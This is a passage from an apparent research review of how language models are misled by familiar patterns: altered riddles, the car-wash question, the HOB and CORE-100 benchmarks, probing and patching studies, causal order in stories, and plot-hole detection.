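GPT-4o used this scheme to mark 50 pieces of reasoning by the five open models. About half of the steps were sound, between 25% and 35% had wrong conclusions, and less than 6% reached correct conclusions by luck. The most common fault in the premises was too little evidence for the conclusion (24% to 27%), followed by unsupported assumptions (21% to 23%). GPT-4o agreed with human markers only 71% of the time, so small differences between these categories mean little.

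The paper claims that recall of the stock solution and needlessly elaborate answers dominate the errors, but these tallies can't confirm it because none of the categories is for remembered solutions. A model that repeats the memorized probability for randomly moving ants could be counted as making an unsupported assumption or misrepresenting the clues, but so could a model that had never seen the puzzle and made a careless mistake.

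#### The effect of the prompts

The researchers then wrote a stricter prompt, instructing the model to read the problem twice, list what is given, solve it step by step and check the answer against the original question. They also forbade memorised solutions, outside knowledge and unstated assumptions, and allowed the model to reply that information was missing.

All five open models improved. InternLM gained the most, from 26.8% to 36.9%, and Llama the least, from 30.9% to 35.6%, which is seven more puzzles out of 149. Qwen remained the best, rising from 49.7% to 56.4%. For the closed models, the researchers give only an overall improvement of about 10%. Because the prompt changed many things at once, the gains don't show whether the ban on memorised solutions helped or whether the models read more carefully. The researchers refined the wording after seeing how models failed on benchmark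 problems, so the prompt may work less well on other kinds of question.

The paper's comparison of "thinking" and "non-thinking" models needs similar caution. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. But o3 is also newer and better in other ways, so the gap may not come from thinking alone. We can learn little from the study by Fascendini and colleagues about what its models could do with time to think.

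### Remembering a riddle, expecting a trick and misreading

All three studies found that models often answer an altered riddle or puzzle as if it were the familiar version. This could have at least three causes. A model may recall the answer to that particular riddle. It may treat riddles in general as trick questions, without recalling this one. Or it may misread the text, for example by overlooking that the cowboy leaves on Monday.

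Only the general expectation of tricks is a genre effect, because it applies to any riddle in which something seems impossible until the solver finds an unusual reading, including newly written ones. Remembering that the horse is named Friday isn't a genre effect, because that memory concerns one riddle, much as the remembered Einstein grid in Beyer and Reed's experiment concerned one puzzle. Misreading isn't a genre effect either, although a strong expectation could make a solver see "Friday" where the text has "Monday".

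Different questions would separate the causes. One could be an invented riddle, such as "A pianist sits down in a brightly lit hall and reads her music without difficulty. How can she see the notes?" The correct answer is that the lights are on. The riddle has no famous version with a different answer, so a model that answers that she is blind and reads Braille is probably responding as if the question were a trick. A plain question can test for misreading, such as "A man arrives on Friday and stays for three days. On which day does he leave?"

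| Question | If the model recalls one riddle | If it expects tricks | If it misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous riddle without its trick | the old answer | a trick, old or new | the old answer, if it overlooks the change |
| New riddle-like question without a trick | correct | a new trick | various errors |
| The same facts in a plain question | correct | correct | various errors |

Fascendini and colleagues' study covers only the first row. Its label for an invented trick includes both the original trick and any new one, so the 90.8% figure combines recall of the original with a general expectation that riddles have tricks. Counting how many of those answers repeated the original solution would only partly separate the two, because the general expectation could also lead a model to the original trick. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama and Qwen could complete few riddles from memory, yet the researchers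 estimate that they still used tricks on 36% to 42% of the altered riddles, which is weak evidence of a general expectation.

The retold puzzles in Unpuzzles drop the wording that could trigger memory of a particular puzzle, but they keep the form of a brainteaser. Models do better on them, which is evidence that recall caused some of the errors on the versions that kept the wording. The brainteaser form could be behind some of the remaining errors, along with other causes.

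One riddle from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues offers another way to tell whether a model is recalling a familiar answer or looking for a trick. A man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog crosses without getting its fur wet or using the bridge. In the classic version, the river is frozen. The variant is set on a hot, rainy day, which makes ice implausible, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. A model that recalls the classic will answer that the river is frozen, but one that looks for a trick has a chance of being right. More items like this would show which tendency is stronger.

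Misreading alone probably doesn't explain the better models' errors. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study about kissing and hugging, reports perfect accuracy for one of OpenAI's o1 models on short, simple statements. Such a model shouldn't often overlook a changed number in a short puzzle, unless something about the puzzle makes the change hard to notice. The replies about the lions also suggest that misreading isn't the only cause, since those models repeated the changed number before giving the old answer. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues chose those replies as examples, so the replies don't show how often this happens.

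### Newer models

There appears to be no published result on altered riddles for a model released after June 2026. The nearest is a single developer's informal test from May 2026, *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026). GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 94 short questions, including modified riddles, with medium to maximum reasoning effort. Every run got 92 or 93 right. Four questions caused errors and, judging by their labels, none was a modified riddle.

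GPT-5.4 was tested both here and by Fascendini and colleagues, where it scored 43.3% on altered riddles without thinking mode. The difference would be expected if extended reasoning largely solved the problem, but the two tests also used different questions. The developer accepted some additional answers after the first scoring, and the result is still debatable. Four of the six runs lost a point for counting both the magician and the person he had pretended to saw in half.

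*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) covers newer models but uses ordinary puzzles. On 255 human-written puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol got 74.8% right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 66.1% and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, got 62.9%. The uncertainty ranges for the two Claude models overlap. These scores don't show how well the models handle altered puzzles. In the riddle study, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the genuine riddles almost perfectly but failed most of the altered versions.

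## The car-wash question: knowing a requirement and not using it

The altered riddles still looked like riddles, which gave a model some reason to answer as if there were a trick. The car-wash question looks like an ordinary request for advice. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there.

A user named Kévin posted the question on Mastodon in February 2026. He had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four answers were to walk, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The advice can sound sensible. One reply in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* included the argument that starting the car and finding a parking spot would take longer than walking.

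In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich repeated the test more widely for Opper, a company whose software connects customers to many models. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. According to a summary on daily.dev, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive" on a single run, and only five chose it on all ten runs. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said drive. People evidently get the question wrong too, although some may have answered without much thought.

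### An everyday pattern and an unstated requirement

Walking is usually the better choice when a destination is 50 metres away. This pattern is closer to the restaurant script than to a genre template. It has no characters, plot or expected ending, and a model could have learned it from travel advice as easily as from fiction.

The requirement also differs from a premise because the question never states it. The Agatha puzzle states that killers are never richer than their victims, so naming the butler contradicts the text. Advice to walk contradicts nothing in the car-wash question, but it won't get the car washed. The model has to supply the fact that the car must be at the car wash. Jo reports that online commenters connected this with the *frame problem*, the old difficulty in AI research of getting a program to work out which unstated facts matter when it can't check them all.

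A wrong answer could mean that the requirement never came up, or that it came up but had too little influence on the answer. The second possibility resembles how GPT-4 kept ruling out Agatha as the killer even after agreeing that she met the conditions. In both cases, a familiar cue suggests an answer that a less prominent fact should overrule. The same mechanism could therefore cause errors in murder stories and everyday errands, but the similarity of the errors isn't enough to establish that.

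### Distance against the requirement

Distance has an advantage over most story cues, because an experimenter can vary it smoothly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, did this with seven open models. They used 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, and compared the car-wash question with one about going out for coffee, where walking really is right for short distances. Instead of letting the models write a reply, they measured the probability of "walk" and "drive" as the immediate answer:

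> s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A model prefers walking when s is above zero. If the requirement worked like a strict rule, s would stay below zero for the car wash at every distance. In all seven models it instead fell gradually as the distance grew, much as it did for coffee, only from a lower starting point:

> s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee) − a roughly constant amount

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for odds written in logarithms, with the usual preference for walking as the prior and the requirement as the evidence. For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, s was 8.4 for coffee, which means odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking. For the car wash it was 4.9, or about 130 to 1. The requirement greatly reduced the odds, but they still favoured walking.

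Only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on all six phrasings of the car-wash question. Its preference for walking was weak, at about 2.5 to 1 even when the errand was getting coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to reverse it. A model can therefore get the right answer without a better grasp of the requirement.

These measurements may not carry over to written answers. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote full replies to a wider set of questions like this one, it was right 31.7% of the time, one of the worst results among 14 models.

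### Which requirements models miss

The wider set belongs to the *Heuristic Override Benchmark* (HOB), which Li, Zhang and colleagues describe in the same paper. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and each scenario in HOB sets one, such as choosing the nearest or cheapest option, against an unstated requirement. The researchers tested 14 models on 142 prompts in which the requirement applied, collected ten answers to each and had another model, Qwen3-32B, mark them. Average accuracy was 84.2%, but it depended heavily on the type of requirement:

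| Requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | the car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | the shop must be open | 81.7% |
| Scope | a petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | a person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | a car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Most models can use unstated requirements, but presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14. Llama 4 Scout got 29.4% of these answers right, GPT-5.4 got 60.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1%. One possible reason for the difficulty is that the problem is obvious when you picture someone carrying a sofa down the street, but not when you picture someone walking to a car wash.

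The researchers also wrote versions of 19 scenarios with a strong, a medium and a weak cue, for instance by making the car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue, which fits the gradual competition in the distance experiment.

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, also found that presence requirements were unusually hard. The benchmark has 100 short questions in 20 categories, and Tang tested eight Claude and GPT models on it. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairs. The category containing it, "implicit physical constraint", tied for hardest:

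| BrainBench category | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit physical constraint | 40.0% |
| Wrong vantage point | 40.0% |
| Semantic scope trick | 50.0% |
| Default assumption hijack | 51.7% |
| Goal–means mismatch | 78.3% |
| Scale or growth intuition | 95.0% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got every answer in the first category wrong, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 73% right. "Default assumption hijack" is the category closest to a narrative prior. Its questions can lead a model to fill in unstated details with stereotypes, such as assuming that a surgeon is a man.

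Each category has only five questions, so the ranking could easily change with different ones. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the published totals are out of 300, which fits three runs of 100 questions. If there were three runs, the 6.7 points that Claude Opus 4.6 lost on implicit physical constraints with extended thinking would be a single answer out of 15. Tang writes that the models know cars must be present at car washes and fail to activate that knowledge, but BrainBench doesn't test whether they know this.

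### When the requirement no longer applies

A model that always recommends driving will pass the car-wash test even if it doesn't use the fact that the car needs to be there. To detect this, Li, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 141 HOB prompts so that the requirement no longer applied. In one, the person only wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash, so walking is fine. Average accuracy fell to 73.9%, and 11 of the 14 models did worse than on the prompts with an active requirement. One fell by only 0.1 point, but Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 88.9% to 63.0% and Llama 4 Scout from 80.8% to 51.9%.

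The rewrites should be easier, because the rule of thumb now gives the right answer. A model that does worse on them seems to be overcorrecting, much like one that invents tricks for riddles that have none. It may have learned to favour the cautious or laborious option, which helps only when there is a hidden requirement.

HOB can't confirm this explanation, because most rewrites changed more than the requirement. Of the 100 pairs the researchers checked, only 4 were close enough to count as matched pairs, and the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average. Human annotators also agreed with the automatic grader less often on the rewrites.

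Some later papers cite different HOB figures, taken from an earlier version of the paper. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports that 12 of 14 models did worse on the rewrites, by up to 39 points, and that no model exceeded 75%. These numbers agree with a stricter score in the current tables, which counts a prompt as solved only if all ten answers are right. On that score, 12 models also did worse on the rewrites, with Llama 4 Scout falling by 38.5 points. The 75% limit matches the strict score over all 500 HOB prompts, including the rewrites and other variants, but the best model reached 84.5% on the 142 prompts with an active requirement.

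Li, Zhang and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, to better test for overcorrection. It has 100 matched pairs, and the two versions in each pair differ by very few words. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, removes the need for a vehicle. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the better action and the edit reversed their choice. Ten models then picked one of two labelled options, so the researchers didn't need an AI to grade the answers.

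When there was no requirement, all ten models chose the more laborious action too often, in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% of the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it usually chose the laborious action in 19 of the 100 scenarios without one. Even here, the models met presence requirements only 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for the other types.

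CORE-100 is much stronger evidence than the HOB rewrites, but it still leaves some ambiguity. A model that recommends driving home with a lamp may be treating the lamp like a couch, or it may tend to recommend driving in general. Only the first is strictly overcorrection, and we can't tell which is happening from the model's choices alone.

### Probes and routing

Li, Krishnan and Padman's study, from August 2026, looks inside models to find out why they miss requirements. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some fact about the prompt. In this study it takes the form:

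> P(requirement applies) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights the probe learns, w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight, and b is a constant. The model doesn't change. If the probe works on scenarios outside its training set, the hidden states contain information that separates prompts with the requirement from prompts without it.

The researchers trained probes on two open models to predict whether the requirement applies, using the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The best probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes worked about equally well on prompts with and without the requirement. The researchers concluded that both models represent whether the requirement applies.

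The researchers call the step that carries this information into the answer *routing*. They first measured the correlation between the probe's score and the model's preference for the correct answer over the tempting one. At the layers where the probes worked best, the correlation was 0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B, both below the 0.30 threshold they had set for successful routing.

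Li, Krishnan and Padman then used *activation patching*, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They took the state from a version of the prompt that stated the requirement outright and used it to replace the state at the end of the ordinary prompt. This multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 590 in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that missing a hidden requirement is a problem of routing, not of knowledge.

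#### Applying the requirement too often or too rarely

The study also classifies 14 models by their accuracy when the requirement applies minus their accuracy when it doesn't. A difference above 10 points means the model applies requirements too often, and one below −10 means it applies them too rarely.

Seven models were above 10 points: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Qwen3.5-27B. Only the two GPT-OSS models were below −10. DeepSeek R1, Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B fell in between.

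These labels depend a great deal on the test. The study calls its own scenarios CORE100, but it draws them from HOB, and the researchers collected their data in May 2026, before the validated CORE-100 pairs existed. The same subtraction on the published CORE-100 results gives a different picture for several models:

| Model | Routing study | CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | +29 points | +20 points |
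| Claude Opus 4.6 | +28 | +18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +9 | +9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3 | +22 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1 | +15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −19 | +11 |

GPT-5.4 is balanced in the other test but the most lopsided of the ten models in CORE-100, and GPT-OSS-120B leans in opposite directions in the two tests. Llama and Claude tend to over-apply requirements in both, but models don't seem to fall into stable types.

### Whether the knowledge is there and unused

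The probe results offer some support for the claim. Qwen3-14B got about 24% of its answers wrong, while the probe misclassified only 5.5% of the prompts, so the probe was right in at least three-quarters of the cases where the model answered wrongly. In those cases, the hidden states contained some information that distinguished the two kinds of prompt, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

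The probe may be detecting something other than knowledge of the requirement. If one prompt is about washing a car and the other is about buying a gift card, a probe can separate them by the errand alone. There is reason to suspect this because the probe on GPT-OSS-20B was already 87.5% accurate at layer 4, almost as good as at its best layer, and early layers tend to reflect wording more than worked-out consequences. A probe trained on the CORE-100 pairs would be more convincing, especially if it also worked on a type of requirement that was missing from its training data.

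The routing correlation is also hard to interpret. The correct answer is "drive" when the requirement applies and "walk" when it doesn't, so a model that used the requirement perfectly would strongly prefer the correct answer in both cases, while the probe's score would be high in one and low in the other. If the researchers pooled both kinds of prompt, the correlation could be close to zero even for that model.

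Patching is better evidence because it changes the model's processing and measures the result. But the copied state comes from a prompt that explicitly states the requirement, so the experiment shows that Qwen3-14B can use the information once it is supplied. The state might also carry the answer "drive" rather than the reason for it. However, copying the same state into prompts without the requirement only slightly reduced the preference for the correct answer, and a copied "drive" should have reduced it much more. Copying states from unrelated scenarios would be a useful check, but the paper lists such a control without reporting its result.

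Patching may have failed to repair GPT-OSS-20B because the model's immediate preference, which the researchers measured, apparently missed most of what determined its answers. Before patching, this preference was almost evenly split on prompts without the requirement, although the model's written answers to them were 87% correct. The difference may arise because the model normally reasons before answering. The paper nevertheless calls GPT-OSS-20B the textbook case of failed routing. The paper's definition of a routing bottleneck requires that patching work, so only Qwen3-14B qualifies. The paper also extends its account to the seven models that over-apply requirements, although the researchers probed none of them.

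Part of the behavioural data also looks unreliable. In one experiment, the researchers varied how long four models could think, and accuracy on prompts without the requirement fell sharply. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 76% to between 17% and 20%. But according to the appendix, the setting they varied has no effect on R1, so the change can't have come from extra thinking. The same table lists Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy as −2%, which is impossible.

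Faulty marking could explain the collapse. Li, Zhang and colleagues used an AI marker to grade answers to prompts where the original requirement no longer applied, but they still gave the marker that requirement. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

#### Asking about the missing fact directly

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that contain a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining the plan 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected requests that made a model fail, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

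In some replies, the models mentioned the problem but carried out the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues collected such replies from Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 and asked each model about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. Each model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. This is good evidence that a model can have the relevant knowledge without using it in its answer.

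However, the follow-up questions covered only replies in which the model had already noticed the problem. DeepSeek R1 gave such replies to 16.1% of the requests, and in 59.7% it carried out the plan without mentioning any problem. A model might lack the knowledge when it mentions no problem, but the researchers didn't ask about those cases again.

They also report that GLM-5.1 went along with the request 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem. That figure excludes replies in which it recognised the problem and declined. Including them lowers it to about 56%.

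*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found the same separation in a small experiment on the car-wash question itself. It reports 20 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 under a long prompt that included a reasoning procedure called STAR. Seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those recommended driving. Another four recommended driving without mentioning the requirement. Since a model writes its reply from beginning to end, some of the five that mentioned the requirement but didn't recommend driving may have recommended walking first and mentioned the car too late to affect the advice.

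## Expectations about event order and coherence, and their traces inside models

The car-wash question hardly has a plot, but texts about connected events involve two more expectations that a model could learn from stories. One is that stories describe causes before effects, as in "a storm breaks, a tree falls, and traffic stops." The other is that events fit what the story has set up, so guests at a formal dinner wear formal clothes. Both are usually right, but either can conflict with what a particular text states.

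Detective fiction often breaks the expectation that a story will present causes before effects, because it opens with a body and leaves the cause to the last chapter. A model that predicts causes first probably learned this from ordinary storytelling, news and textbooks rather than from one genre.

### When the effect comes first

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation with stories whose causal structure they fixed in advance. A language model generated a large set of unrelated events. The researchers then arranged 4 to 20 of them in a chain, each causing the next, and had the model write one sentence per link. In the forward stories, each sentence gives the cause before the effect. The reversed stories give the effect first and run from the end of the chain to its beginning.

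One reversed story starts with a charity fundraiser, "made possible because of the successful wine tasting event". In the second sentence, the wine tasting happens because of an art exhibition.

> Order of mention: fundraiser, wine tasting, exhibition
> Order of causation: exhibition → wine tasting → fundraiser

A model that treats the first order as the second reverses both links. It answers that the fundraiser caused the exhibition, not the other way around. World knowledge can't correct this mistake, because a fundraiser could just as easily lead to an exhibition. In a story about a burst pipe and a flooded cellar, a model could use world knowledge to get the direction right without reading closely.

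Unlike the requirement in the car-wash question, the causal links are in the text, so both wrong answers contradict a stated premise.

GPT-4o did very well on the forward stories and much worse on the reversed ones, especially when the chains were long. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples barely helped, even though one of the examples was a reversed story. Graduate students who checked 150 of the stories almost always reconstructed the exact chain, so unclear writing doesn't explain the errors.

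Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models had the same weakness. All of these models date from 2024, as does the first version of *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). The later version adds GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, which was about as accurate on reversed stories as on forward ones. GPT-5 also made a few mistakes on the forward stories, which Yamin and colleagues take as a sign that it was reasoning instead of following a shortcut. Its similar accuracy in both directions is better evidence of reasoning, since the mistakes could have many causes.

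### When the story conflicts with world knowledge

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote stories that go against common sense. In one, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which causes happiness, which improves the character's thinking. They told these stories in forward order so that the order of events could not mislead the models. The correct answer to whether the stressful job led to happiness is therefore yes, but GPT-4o generally got such questions right only when the story agreed with its world knowledge.

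Yamin and colleagues repeated the test with links from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims taken from Wikipedia and other web pages. They first asked the model which links would be atypical in the real world, and it picked about 5%, such as stream bank erosion causing higher prices. The researchers then turned chains of links into stories, either by having GPT-4o write them or by joining sentences from the original web pages. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

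| Story and method | Link fits world knowledge | Link conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o, direct answer | 99.8% | 67.2% |
| Written by GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 99.6% | 73.1% |
| Written by GPT-4o, causal graph | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Joined web sentences, direct answer | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| Joined web sentences, step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Joined web sentences, causal graph | 97.9% | 93.2% |

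Every conflicting link is part of the story's chain, so the right answer is always yes. GPT-4o's score of 52.1% means it denied almost half of the links. Lampinen and colleagues found this kind of content effect in syllogisms, and here it appears in connected text.

Some of the denials may be reasonable. In one chain, bankruptcy leads to bad credit, then rejection, then anger. In the version made from web sentences, a lender rejects a loan application, but the angry person is a bully with an abusive upbringing. Only the word "rejection" connects the two, so a careful reader could deny that the bankruptcy caused the anger. GPT-4o's version of this chain follows one woman throughout. On stories written that way, the model still scored more than 30 points lower when they conflicted with world knowledge, so mismatched sentences can't explain the whole effect.

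GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse than the Llama models on the invented stories that defy common sense. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models learned from more data and so had more knowledge that could interfere. GPT-5 did much better, which again suggests that extended reasoning helps, although GPT-5 is also a newer model.

### When a causal graph helps

For the "causal graph" rows, GPT-4o listed all the events in causal order, joined by arrows, and a program extracted the answers from the list. This method also worked very well on the reversed stories from the first experiment, where it was about 50% better than the other methods and as accurate as on forward stories.

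The gain disappeared when the researchers gave GPT-4o both the story and its own graph and asked the question again, even though the graph showed the right order. Yamin and colleagues conjecture that building the graph makes the model work through the whole story, and that seeing the story again brings back the shortcut.

The success on reversed stories is convincing because a model that copied the order of mention would have got every link backwards. The high scores on conflicting stories are less convincing because those stories run forward, so copying the order of mention produces a perfect graph. The instructions also required a single chain containing every event, so the model could deny a link only by reversing it. GPT-4o could therefore have scored 98.7% without accepting any of the strange links.

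Extracting a graph helped much less when the events did not form a simple chain. In one example, heavy rain causes both a power cut and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam. GPT-4o was only slightly worse at these stories than at chains, but the graph did little to improve its answers. The power cut and the flooding don't cause each other, so putting the events in order is not enough.

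### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) examines the second expectation, that events fit what came before. The study used 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from psychological research on reading. In one pair, Mary has either been a strict vegetarian for ten years or never worried about her diet. Both versions then contain the same critical sentence, in which she orders a cheeseburger and fries. Human readers notice such conflicts as soon as they reach the critical sentence.

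The researchers tested six open models. They measured the probability each model assigned to the critical sentence, and it was lower in the incoherent version for all six. They also trained probes, like those in the routing study, to tell the two versions apart from the model's hidden states. Finally, they asked the models to judge the stories, including by rating their coherence from 1 to 7.

| Model | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Model's own judgment | Mean rating, coherent / incoherent |
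|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% | 6.26 / 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 76.5% | 6.47 / 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 72.0% | 6.63 / 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 70.7% | 6.21 / 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0% | 60.0% | 51.7% | 6.17 / 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% | 6.17 / 5.00 |

De Langis and colleagues conclude that models register incoherence internally but can't reliably report it. The ratings support this for some models, such as Qwen2.5 7B, which gave the coherent and incoherent versions of stories almost the same rating, although a probe could usually tell them apart. But Llama 3.1 70B rated the incoherent versions nearly two points lower on average.

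The comparison also favours the probes. Researchers trained them on labelled stories and applied them to the sentence where the conflict occurs, while the models had to find that sentence themselves. The probe applied at the end of the story is a fairer comparison, and two of the models were more accurate than that probe. With only 50 stories, differences of this size could be due to chance.

Information about the conflict may still be available at the end despite the drop between the two probes, because a language model can attend to the hidden states of earlier tokens, including those at the cheeseburger sentence. The two models that reasoned before answering, both with about 8 billion parameters, did not solve the problem and sometimes reported conflicts that weren't there. Qwen3 8B, for instance, reported a conflict because a man who goes for walks also does other exercise.

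#### Settings and characters

In 10 of the 25 incoherent stories, an event violates the setting, as when rain falls on a family's desert holiday. In the other 15, a character acts out of character, like Mary, the vegetarian, or a dog lover who hides from a dog. Both the models' probabilities and the probes generally distinguished coherent from incoherent versions better when the violation involved the setting. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models rely more on general world knowledge than on facts established in the story. It is general knowledge that rain is rare in deserts, but a model can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story.

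This difference matters for puzzles, because a premise about whom Aunt Agatha hates is also true only in its story. If models are less sensitive to such facts, a general expectation could override them more easily. But the study has few stories of each kind, and the conflicts may not be equally strong.

Human readers reportedly show no such difference. They spent about 1.97 seconds on the critical sentence in the setting stories and 1.91 seconds in the character stories, and the gap was not significant. But these averages don't measure how much the conflict slowed readers in each kind of story, which the researchers didn't test because they had too little human data.

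#### Incoherent or just unexpected

None of these conflicts is a strict contradiction. It can rain in a desert, and a vegetarian can start eating meat again after ten years. A model that gives such a story a high coherence rating may be applying a looser standard than the researchers do. For the same reason, a low probability for the cheeseburger sentence may reflect how unexpected the event is, even if the model has not detected that the story is incoherent.

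To separate incoherence from unexpectedness, de Langis and colleagues used a third version in which Mary's friend has confused her with somebody else, so Mary was never a vegetarian. This makes the story coherent, although the text still mentions a strict vegetarian before the cheeseburger arrives. Probes distinguished this version from the incoherent one only 41% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers infer that the models may be tracking what is statistically expected in stories rather than whether the story makes sense.

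The probes also failed to distinguish the explained version from the ordinary coherent one, scoring between 43% and 54%. If they were detecting surprise, and the cheeseburger was still surprising after the explanation, they should have been able to tell these versions apart. The results therefore don't establish either interpretation. Probes trained on so few stories may be unable to detect small differences.

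### Plot holes in fairy tales

Plot holes can be closer to true contradictions. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, define a continuity error as a statement whose negation follows from the rest of the story and what readers normally know. Suppose a fairy tale introduces a woodcutter who has lost his left hand, and later has him clap. To notice the error, the reader has to remember the missing hand and know that clapping takes two hands.

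The researchers created such errors in existing stories:

1. GPT-4o divided a story into three acts and extracted facts from the first.
2. It chose facts that mattered somewhat to the later plot. Changing a trivial fact would make no difference, and changing a central one would make the story absurd.
3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the whole story with one fact reversed. In the example, the woodcutter would now have both hands from the start.
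4. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. GPT-4o filtered the results, and at least three people checked each remaining story.

People accepted 207 of about 300 stories. The benchmark adds 207 unaltered stories, for a total of 414, with an average length of 731 words. Models must say whether a story contains an error. In a harder version, they must also identify a sentence that causes the error and a sentence that it contradicts.

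GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B all struggled. On a second set of stories, between 1,200 and 4,000 words long, almost all models did little better than guessing. Giving o1 and o3-mini more time to reason didn't help and sometimes made their results worse. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) reports an accuracy of 63% for o3-mini and about 53% for Qwen2.5-32B on the yes-or-no question. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The paper also reports that training a model on the task improved its results.

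A model would miss the error if it read the later acts as a normal story, in which a woodcutter has two hands. It would also miss the error if it lost track of the first act, and the decline in performance on longer stories fits this explanation at least as well. The scoring may also introduce errors, because it treats the unaltered stories as free of plot holes. These stories include old fairy tales and myths, and a model that finds a genuine flaw in one gets no credit.

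Language models also introduce plot holes when they write. Sclar and colleagues had models summarise stories and adapt classic ones to modern settings. Their best-performing detector flagged errors in over 50% more summaries than originals, and in over twice as many adaptations as originals. The detector is unreliable, so some of the increase could be false alarms on text written by models.

### Components that respond to stories

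The studies so far show what models get wrong and what a probe can read from their hidden states. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues went further and switched off parts of three small models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) to see what changed.

They looked for parts that are more active when a text is more like a story. They measured how story-like a text is by its *narrativity*, the average of three ratings from 1 to 5: how far the text centres on one or two characters, how clearly its events form a sequence, and how vividly a reader can imagine its world. Three language models rated 13,530 short passages, ranging from fairy tales to legal contracts. A separate set of 394 passages with human ratings served as a check.

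#### Sparse autoencoder features

The researchers examined attention heads, which move information between tokens, and individual neurons. Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* deals with this by rewriting a hidden state as a sum of a small number of *features*, chosen from the thousands it has learned:

> hidden state ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

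Each d is a fixed list of numbers for one feature, and each z is that feature's activation, or how strongly it is present. For any token, almost every z is zero. For example, one feature might be active on words about physical spaces and another on descriptions of events in order.

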